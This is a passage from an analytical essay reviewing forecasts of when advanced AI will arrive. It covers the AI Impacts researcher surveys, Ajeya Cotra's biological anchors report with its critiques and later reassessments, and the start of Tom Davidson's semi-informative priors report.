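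A separate survey from 2019 makes the stability of forecasts before 2022 less reassuring. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports that newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060. This is close to the 2016 date for HLMI, though the definition is slightly weaker. But among researchers who had also answered in 2016, the HLMI date moved 14 years later in three years, from 2062 to 2076. That shift was larger than the one in 2023 and in the opposite direction. The 2019 respondents also expected many narrower milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, so researchers don't seem to have had a settled view of how narrow progress adds up to HLMI.

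The newer data are weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll's definition of AGI required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a much lower bar than HLMI. An online poll of 103 people also can't represent the field. Still, the 2042 median dates from December 2024, and a new survey with the same questions might well give an earlier year.

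### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour as the point when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet in every survey, researchers have put it between 56 and 104 years later. AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random, so the gap comes from the questions rather than from differences between the researchers who answered them.

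The size of the effect is easiest to see when respondents are asked for the probability of an event within a fixed number of years. Grace reported that in the 2016 survey, the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for the automation of all occupations.

One plausible cause of the gap is what respondents read just before they answer. Those on the full automation branch first estimate when machines could take over several occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and perhaps think about the hardest job they can imagine, before they give a date for all occupations. Those on the HLMI branch get a short abstract definition. If breaking a question into parts improves forecasts, that is a reason to give the later full automation date more weight. But thinking about one occupation that is hard to automate may make people underestimate how quickly a general technology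 would reach the rest. According to Portfolio, the survey team considers the reason for the gap unclear and thinks the different definitions and wordings may contribute.

Answers also depend on whether the question fixes the year or the probability, although both forms describe points on the same curve. If Maria's answers came from a stable belief, she would say "30 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 30 years. In 2016, respondents asked how long until a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%. On a curve shaped like Maria's, 30% at 40 years implies a 50% chance at about 61 years, roughly two decades later than the first group's median answer.

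AI Impacts uses both forms of the question and combines the answers. This is better than using only one, as Müller and Bostrom did with fixed probabilities, but it means the published median blends two inconsistent sets of answers. A five-year difference between two surveys is small compared with either wording effect. The changes over time are more reliable than the dates, because the questions have stayed almost identical since 2016 and any distortion from the wording has probably stayed similar.

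### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 milestones narrower than HLMI, and some of those forecasts can already be checked, unlike the forecasts for HLMI itself. The outcomes below are approximate because deciding when a machine has met a milestone's description takes judgement.

| Milestone | 2016 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker | About 2022 | Not met by 2022 |
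| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | About 2024 | Met about three years early |
| Translate as well as an amateur fluent in both languages | 2024 | About right, perhaps slightly late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open |

Respondents to the 2016 survey were too cautious about language and code, and too optimistic about at least one manual task for robots. Their forecasts for near milestones were off by a few years in each direction, which isn't bad given that large language models didn't exist yet. Their forecast for AI writing a bestseller is more troubling. By the 2023 survey, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, researchers expected this before 2030, about two decades earlier than the 2016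 forecast. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is more like the bestseller than the sorting algorithm, in that the 2016 respondents placed both HLMI and the bestseller far beyond anything they could extrapolate from work in progress.

Scoring milestones this way makes the forecasters look too conservative. A milestone whose forecast date is still in the future can be counted as early but not yet as late, so a list of everything AI has achieved so far overrepresents early arrivals. A fairer test uses only milestones whose forecast dates have passed, and there are few of those.

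Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers in the 2023 survey also gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing each of two tasks by 2028: building a payment processing site and fine-tuning a language model (adapting an existing model with further training). Commercial coding agents were doing both kinds of work by 2026, so neither forecast looks too early.

### Objections

Karnofsky called the answers off the cuff, meaning that the researchers hadn't modelled the important factors or split the question into pieces they could investigate. The wording effects support his view. Someone who had worked through the question carefully would have noticed that HLMI implies the automation of every occupation, and would not have placed their dates most of a century apart.

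Grace largely concedes this. She wrote that there was little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, and that urgent, more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers. She defends the surveys because decisions about AI rest on guesses about the future anyway. Where nobody has a trustworthy model, she would rather hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than rely on the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but a much weaker reason for a funder to prefer 2047 to 2060 as a planning date.

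Selection bias is a more complicated objection because it can push the forecasts in either direction. Karnofsky worried that the surveys would attract enthusiasts, who tend to expect early dates. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by keeping its invitation vague. In 2023, 95% of people who answered any question reached the last page. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that people with first degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the overall forecast earlier. In 2016, respondents from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years.

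The fourth survey probably also reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the published date is too late for this reason as well. But a funder could not learn from either correction who is right. Staff at a leading company have seen more of the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

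Grace's strongest reply on selection bias concerns extinction risk. She found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, the same as the whole sample. This makes it unlikely that worried people inflated the figure by volunteering in large numbers. The comparison doesn't test the HLMI dates, which enthusiasm could bias even among respondents who don't worry about extinction.

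Critics have also asked whether AI Impacts might shape its results to suit its funders, who include Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents. Grace argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing one bias only to feel obliged to introduce another. A better defence is that the questions have remained stable. Slanted wording in 2016 could have affected every forecast date since, but it could hardly have made the dates fall by 19 years.

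AI researchers may not be skilled at forecasting, since knowing how to train a model is different from knowing when someone will train a much better one. The philosopher Émile Torres, in remarks reported by the news site BreezyScroll, said that such polls lack a good track record and cited research from 2012 in which experts' long-range predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. The survey paper itself, as quoted by Gizmodo, says that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Grace adds that individual answers vary so much that most respondents must be quite wrong, though she notes that this doesn't settle how accurate the average is.

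Recent accuracy doesn't yet show whose HLMI forecasts to trust. Epoch AI looked at a different survey, in which people forecast AI progress in 2025, and found that those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about HLMI, because their HLMI dates depend on what they think the tests leave out. Surveying the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, at least makes it possible to build a track record for each person.

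All three revisions in the AI Impacts series moved the forecasts earlier, which is some evidence of a shared error. Good forecasters can't know in advance which way they will change their minds, so over time their dates should move later about as often as earlier. Three revisions is a small sample, and one surprise, the success of large language models, may explain most of the pattern. But the direction fits Karnofsky's 2016 worry that researchers were overlooking the inflow of money and people. Attendance at NeurIPS was already growing rapidly, and several heavily funded laboratories had opened since 2010.

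His remaining reason was that averaging survey answers gives every researcher equal weight. If only a few approaches were general enough to lead to transformative AI, the people working on them would know most about when it would arrive. Researchers might also be too optimistic about fields they didn't know, or fail to see that a problem that looked hard from their own field was tractable from another.

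Karnofsky still preferred surveys to remarks by individual researchers. The prominent researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and had said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years off. Karnofsky could find no systematic argument behind that view. He trusted three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, more than either surveys or individual remarks. They were close friends of his and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample and that relying on them carried risks. But he could question them at length about what was missing from current systems, which he couldn't do with the 29 researchers of the TOP100.

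## The biological anchors report

Researchers who answered the surveys gave dates for advanced AI without showing their reasoning. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to derive a date from estimates that other people could inspect. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody could afford that much. Her approach treats computation as the bottleneck, which gives forecasters something concrete to measure, as Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to her report.

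Cotra described the project's origins in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. By early 2019 Open Philanthropy was working out which causes should get most of a planned increase in giving, and it wanted a firmer basis than deference to the advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. Cotra expected to write a fairly simple evaluation of the advisers' arguments, but the project grew as complications kept coming up. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) says the report emerged from discussions with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei was one of Karnofsky's 2016 advisers, so the report wasn't a wholly independent check on the 2016 estimate.

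Cotra announced the report on 18 September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she asked readers not to share its key charts on social media. She had put most of her effort into the structure of the framework, and she warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

### How much computation training would take

Cotra began by supposing that somebody tried to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. For most of her estimates she multiplied three quantities:

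training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

- ***F*** is the computation the AI model uses per subjective second, meaning a second of its experience at human speed.
- ***H*** is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience make up one useful data point.
- ***N*** is the number of data points the model needs. It grows with the number of parameters *P*, the adjustable values inside a neural network. From existing networks, Cotra estimated *N* at about 1,700 × *P*^0.8.

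The horizon is how long a model must run before it gets feedback on its output. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, so its horizon is about a second. A model learning to run a company might have to run for a year to get feedback on a decision, so each data point would require a year of computation.

Cotra worked through a small case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with *F* = 10¹¹ and 3 billion parameters, and a horizon of one hour:

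10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At an optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this training run would have cost about $200 million. Cotra thought nobody had built such a model because it would have been worth far less than that.

For a transformative model, she set *F* at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and *P* at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. She was most uncertain about the horizon. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, so she divided the range into three hypotheses. With a horizon of about nine hours, the formula gives roughly 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Her median for that case is lower, 3 × 10³⁴, because she used a distribution for each input instead of a single value.

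She added three anchors that use biology differently, for a total of six. The last column below shows how fast she assumed better algorithms would reduce each requirement after 2020.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Short-horizon neural network | Horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years |
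| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years |
| Long-horizon neural network | Horizon of about one year | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% | – |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already processed about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of roughly $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra reasoned that if this amount were enough for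 TAI, some company would surely have built it already. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and assigned less probability to values up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸.

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplication too. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, that each performed about as much computation as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), and that this went on for 10¹⁶ seconds. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

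For the genome anchor, Cotra kept a horizon of several years but cut the number of parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in human DNA. She was sceptical of this anchor because it implied that researchers could have made a model that learned video games at human speed for only a few million dollars, and they had tried and failed.

Choosing between a long and a short horizon was the hard part. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution had selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need data points of similar length. But she listed several ways around this. People could reward behaviour they expected to pay off later, researchers could train short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. She gave the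 medium horizon the most weight because these shortcuts seemed likely to help somewhat.

The weights are judgements, and Cotra said they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. She was more confident about the cumulative probabilities, putting 80% on TAI needing no more compute than the long-horizon estimate and 90% on it needing no more than the evolution estimate. In the remaining 10% of cases, she assumed no TAI this century.

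### When somebody could afford it

The rest of the calculation depends on three trends. Better algorithms reduce how much computation is needed, and cheaper chips and larger budgets increase how much is available.

For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained leading image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 system needed about 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards TAI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure how much a new method reduces the computation needed to train a transformative model. She settled on halving times of two to three and a half years and capped the total gain, at a factor of about 100 for the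 lifetime anchor. She admitted that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main input, in a passage Scott Alexander later quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double about every two years until it hit 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

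A simplified example shows how the method produces a date. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. Suppose training a transformative model takes 10³⁴ FLOP, which lies between the medians for the genome and medium-horizon anchors. The gap is then 11 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by the same factor *g* every year, closing the gap takes 11 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years.

- At *g* = 3.6, about the rate Cotra expected, it takes about 20 years, so TAI becomes affordable around 2040.
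- At *g* = 10.7, the rate that later data suggest, it takes about 11 years, which gives 2031.

Cotra's own forecast was later than 2040 because growth slows in the full model. On her assumptions, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, when the medium-horizon requirement is about 5 × 10³³, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. From then on, the amount of affordable compute grows about 1.9-fold a year and the requirement falls about 1.4-fold, so the gap narrows by only 2.6-fold a year and closes around 2042. Soon afterwards spending reaches its ceiling and can grow only as fast as the economy, so a long-horizon model isn't affordable until well into the 2050s. The combined forecast also includes a 10% chance that TAI does not arrive this century, so it crosses 50% several years after the medium-horizon anchor does.

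*Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), an earlier review of the report, gives the main results as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra usually rounded the median to 2050, and she put the chance of TAI by 2036 at about 15%. This estimate is close to Karnofsky's 2016 figure of at least 10% for the same date, but it is only half of what a constant yearly chance with the same median would give. She thought an early arrival was so much less likely because of the size of the computing gap, so her probabilities for early dates were only as reliable as her estimate of how fast the gap was closing.

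### Shorter forecasts in 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 Cotra posted an update that moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. The higher probability for 2036 mattered more to funders than the change in the median.

She gave several reasons. She now set a lower bar for what counted as TAI: AI that could automate enough of AI research to make progress much faster. She had also come to doubt that training needed very long horizons, so she gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute. Her original trend projections had not accounted for useful AI systems possibly attracting more investment and speeding up research before TAI arrived. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, sometimes surprisingly fast.

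Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, also for Open Philanthropy, included AI's effect on AI research in the forecast. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI doesn't affect trends in spending, prices and algorithms, but in Davidson's model it does. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a rising share of cognitive tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research. Researchers then improve hardware and algorithms faster, and investors see the revenue and spend more. This makes effective compute grow faster, so AI can take over still more tasks.

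Suppose AI that can do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew a steady 3.6-fold a year, the gap between them would be about seven years. If AI's own contribution raised growth to tenfold a year, the gap would be four years. This contribution also brings the whole forecast forward, because some of it starts before AI can do a fifth of the tasks. According to Alexander's retrospective, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

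Davidson published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but there is good evidence that Open Philanthropy had not been waiting for short timelines to become respectable. It comes from the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. An engineer who did much of the work on the model replied that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results' robustness, and had an essentially final report well before ChatGPT came out. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that such reports usually took Open Philanthropy more than a year. The engineer was recalling events from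 some years earlier and had a stake in the project, but two months does seem far too short to produce a report of that size. So by the end of 2022 there were two newer estimates inside Open Philanthropy, Cotra's and Davidson's, that put the median in the early 2040s, and only one of them was public.

### Whether biology can tell us anything about the date

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses doesn't tell you how much a machine needs, because the machine will work differently and the amount it needs depends on what its designers understand. In his view, if you don't know how to build the machine, your guesses about what it requires have no connection to reality, and averaging them doesn't help. He also expected a new method that a smooth curve for "algorithmic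 progress" couldn't represent.

Karnofsky replied that much of the essay was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard people raise but still found the method useful for setting bounds. Someone can doubt all six medians and still accept that a training run using as much computation as all of evolution would very probably be enough. Cotra supported this claim with the example of AlphaStar, whose entire training used less computation than evolution did in a second. If AlphaStar had been no more efficient than evolution, it should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

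This defence supports the claim that TAI is likely this century better than it supports a median of 2050. An upper bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP is consistent with a real requirement of either 10³⁰ or 10³⁸, and funders were mostly interested in the difference between the two. In his summary for lay readers, Karnofsky nevertheless called Cotra's report the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI.

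Shah answered more directly that people had tried this kind of reasoning on cases where they knew the outcome. Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions usually used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If gaps like these are fairly stable across fields, the brain is a reasonable starting point for AI. But Shah conceded that the evidence amounted to one eight-page document. He wanted clear rules for choosing what to compare, many more examples, and a check of whether the gaps had been similar in 1950 or 2000. He thought bio anchors was a bad way to predict timelines, but better than the alternatives.

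David Roodman, who read a draft in April 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, which gives every framework a share of the probability (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). Averaging helps when several methods estimate the same thing with independent errors, but not when the process that produced the estimates is unsound. One writer made this point in a published reply to Alexander's retrospective, arguing that the combined computation of nematodes has no obvious bearing on how hard it was for humans to evolve. The writer took Cotra's decision to keep that anchor as a reason to distrust the rest.

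Alexander answered that the extreme anchors make hardly any difference. The high and low ones roughly cancel, so a forecast using only the medium-horizon anchor would come out almost the same. He is right about the median, but this makes the six anchors look less useful. If the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date as all six, the date depends on the reader accepting that anchor. The others mainly widen the distribution and so add to its tails.

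In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a model similar to Cotra's that estimates the training computation needed for TAI from scaling laws, the measured relationships between training computation and performance, instead of biological anchors. With its default inputs, the model gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch's staff didn't treat those outputs as their overall view. Epoch also used newer data on growth, so removing the anchors may not explain why the model's date is earlier than Cotra's.

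### Which inputs the date depends on

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the report was much simpler than it looked. If chips keep getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford any computing requirement, even that of rerunning evolution. On this reading, most of the forecast restates the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, will continue. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it is still useful to calculate when affordable computing power will reach the requirement. But he agreed with the larger point that an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs its author had largely guessed. Algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned only in passing as a second example, turned out to be the important example.

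Daniel Kokotajlo liked the framework but thought Cotra had put far too little probability on lower training requirements. In his essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he asked readers to imagine that AI researchers in 2020 had a trillion times more computation, and described several things they could have built. Anyone who thinks it very likely that one of these would have been transformative has to put most of the probability below about 10³⁵ FLOP, where Cotra put only a little over half. When Kokotajlo changed only her distribution, using one he considered reasonable, the median date for transformative AI came out at about 2030.

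Rose Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's inputs with those of participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Hadshar found that growth in spending on computation made the largest difference to the result. The participants expected spending to double about every seven to eleven years, while Cotra expected it to double every somewhat over two years. With the inputs of the tournament's superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests), Cotra's model gave only a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. But the tournament had no questions about training requirements, so Hadshar could only rank the inputs it covered.

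Both of them can be right, because the effect of the compute requirement on the date depends on the growth rate. Each additional order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by several years when growth is slow, so a dispute over the anchors matters a great deal then, but it moves the date much less when growth is fast. The arithmetic from the simplified example shows this for all six anchors, assuming constant growth from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and no ceilings.

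| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates for the six anchors span 23 years at the slower growth rate and about 13 at the faster one. The date for the evolution anchor, which requires the most computation, is 15 years earlier at the faster rate.

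In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed several of Cotra's parameters and got earlier dates. He later added that his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier. He also argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra had used wide distributions for the training requirement but single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

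That choice made the early tail too thin. In the simplified example, suppose a forecaster considers 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth equally likely. She should then assign a 50% probability to the requirement becoming affordable within 11 years. If she uses only 3.6, she gets a single date 20 years away. Cotra published aggressive and conservative versions of her forecast, along with a spreadsheet that let readers try their own numbers. But readers had little reason to try a different rate of algorithmic progress unless they already doubted hers, and the headline probabilities didn't include uncertainty about the rate.

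### How the inputs have fared

By 2025, forecasters had five years of data to compare with the forecasts. John Crox made the comparison for Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's measurements and its projections of what AI companies planned to do next. Most of his results apply to Cotra's report as well, and Alexander used them in February 2026 to work out what had gone wrong.

Cotra and Davidson were close on the inputs that seem hardest to guess, namely how much companies would be willing to spend and how fast the price of computation would fall, so they more or less foresaw giant data centres. They did not account for companies running each training job for longer. Overall, Crox found that they had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold.

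Faster algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, and faster growth in physical computation accounts for the rest. The two forecasts had AI training becoming about 1.3 times as efficient each year, compared with Epoch's figure of 3.0. Correcting only this rate would shorten the simplified example from 20 years to 12, and correcting everything would shorten it to 11.

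Alexander traced the error to Cotra's main source. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task and most of the large efficiency gains had already been made, while frontier systems still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had also adjusted the published rate downwards, but this contributed less to the error. The published rate, a halving every 16 months, is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Had she used it unchanged, the simplified example would take 16 or 17 years, which is still much too long if Epoch is right. She could hardly have found the right number in the literature of 2020, but she could have given a much wider range.

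The figure of 3.0 is uncertain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive versions of Qwen, a family of language models, at the same level of computation. Its best estimate is an improvement of about fourfold a year, but it makes only a few comparisons, and their results range from almost no improvement to tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks for the inventions behind the gains and has trouble finding enough to explain them. It attributes a two- or threefold saving in total to "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network at each step, and less than 1.5-fold to five other well-known changes combined. At threefold a year, algorithms would have become 81 times as efficient in four years, which is much more than these changes explain. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from better training data or from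 combinations of small changes that nobody has separated out. But even if the true rate is only twofold, effective compute would be growing about sevenfold a year and the gap in the example would close in 13 years, so Cotra's rate would still be too slow.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030. Shah blames the original forecast's late date on a different omission, the acceleration that AI causes before it becomes transformative. Davidson had added that acceleration, which took about ten years off the median, and the newer growth rates took off another 13. Growth rates are on record for 2020–2025, but the acceleration was still mostly a prediction because, by Alexander's account, AI had barely begun to speed up its own development in those years.

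Alexander also tried to score the anchors, with less success. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and checks whether AI can do them. Alexander concluded that the short-horizon anchor was ruled out because systems had passed tasks that take people seconds and were moving through those that take hours. But METR's horizon is the length of a task, while Cotra's is the amount of experience in one training data point, and she explicitly allowed that short-horizon training could produce skills that carry over to longer work. Companies train language models largely by having them predict the next word, though they now add practice on longer tasks, so models that can work for hours are some evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute in 2026 is around 10²⁹ FLOP, which is above the lifetime anchor's median but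 about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's.

On Yudkowsky's critique, Alexander gave him credit for expecting TAI before 2050. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find a better method, and deep learning seemed to be succeeding quickly. No new paradigm had overturned the trends in training computation. The closest candidate was test-time compute, in which a model does more computation while working on an answer. It sped up progress from 2024 on, but Alexander thought it too small to count as the kind of break Yudkowsky had predicted.

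The published reply to Alexander disagreed on this point, arguing that test-time compute explained a large part of the recent acceleration and that Cotra's method couldn't represent such a change. By this account, GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. If models still improved as much as expected, something outside Cotra's equation was driving the improvement. A commenter defended her, arguing that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can give a one-off gain of perhaps two years without changing the long-run trend. The main question is whether a change like this belongs in the algorithmic term. Counting it there saves the framework, but the term then covers anything that turns out to matter, and nobody can extrapolate it from a history of image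 classifiers.

The reply also objected to giving Cotra credit for structure when the answer was wrong, and argued that forecasts should be judged by whether they come true. By that standard it is too early to judge either side, because TAI hasn't arrived and critics have so far compared the 2050 median only with newer forecasts. The data do contradict the growth rate behind that median. If TAI arrives in the 2040s, as the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey implies for HLMI, effective compute will have passed all of Cotra's anchors, including evolution, several years earlier. In that case the anchors, which looked like the most solid part of her report in 2020, will have failed.

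## The semi-informative priors report

Cotra's date depended on detailed estimates about brains, training and algorithms. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), came out six months later and uses hardly any such knowledge. Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Once a year this person hears how many researchers the field has, how much computation they use, and whether anybody has built AGI. Up to 2021, the answer to the last question has always been "no". Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later year.

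Davidson's report takes what forecasters call an outside view, relying on how similar efforts have gone, while Cotra's takes an inside view, relying on an account of how someone would build advanced AI. Davidson focused on the end of 2036 so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% for TAI. Davidson was forecasting AGI, which is mostly a stricter standard than TAI, so a somewhat lower probability wouldn't contradict Karnofsky's estimate.

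### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past *n* days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100% even after three days, which is too confident. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, before dividing.

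Davidson treats each year of AGI research as a trial and counts 64 failures from 1956 to 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036.

Before any failures, the rule gives a probability of one half. Somebody who used it at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is too optimistic for an ambitious research project. The rule's estimates are still too high in 2020, because they account only for past failures and ignore the other reasons for doubt that existed from the start. The estimates also depend on the length of a trial, which they shouldn't. With trials of one month instead of one year, the chance of AGI in the first decade rises from 91% to 99%, and with trials of two years it falls to 83%.

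Davidson came to distrust the common shortcut, based on the same rule, of assuming that something which has lasted *Y* years will probably last about another *Y*. We know enough about buildings, for example, to expect one that has stood for a month to stand for much longer than another month.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's basic set-up and turned its hidden assumptions into four inputs that a forecaster has to choose:

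- **First-trial probability:** the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- **Virtual successes:** the number of imaginary successes in the record at the start, which controls how fast real failures lower the estimate. Laplace's value is 1.
- **Start date:** the point from which failures count as evidence.
- **Trial definition:** what counts as one attempt, such as a year or a given increase in research effort.

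With one virtual success, the formula is short enough to derive here. Write the first-trial probability as 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *n*), so the chance that it fails is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is the product of *m* such fractions:

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

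Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With a 1956 start and *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%. The table gives the probability for other values of *N*, still with one trial per year.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Year the chance reaches 50% |
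|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 2085 |
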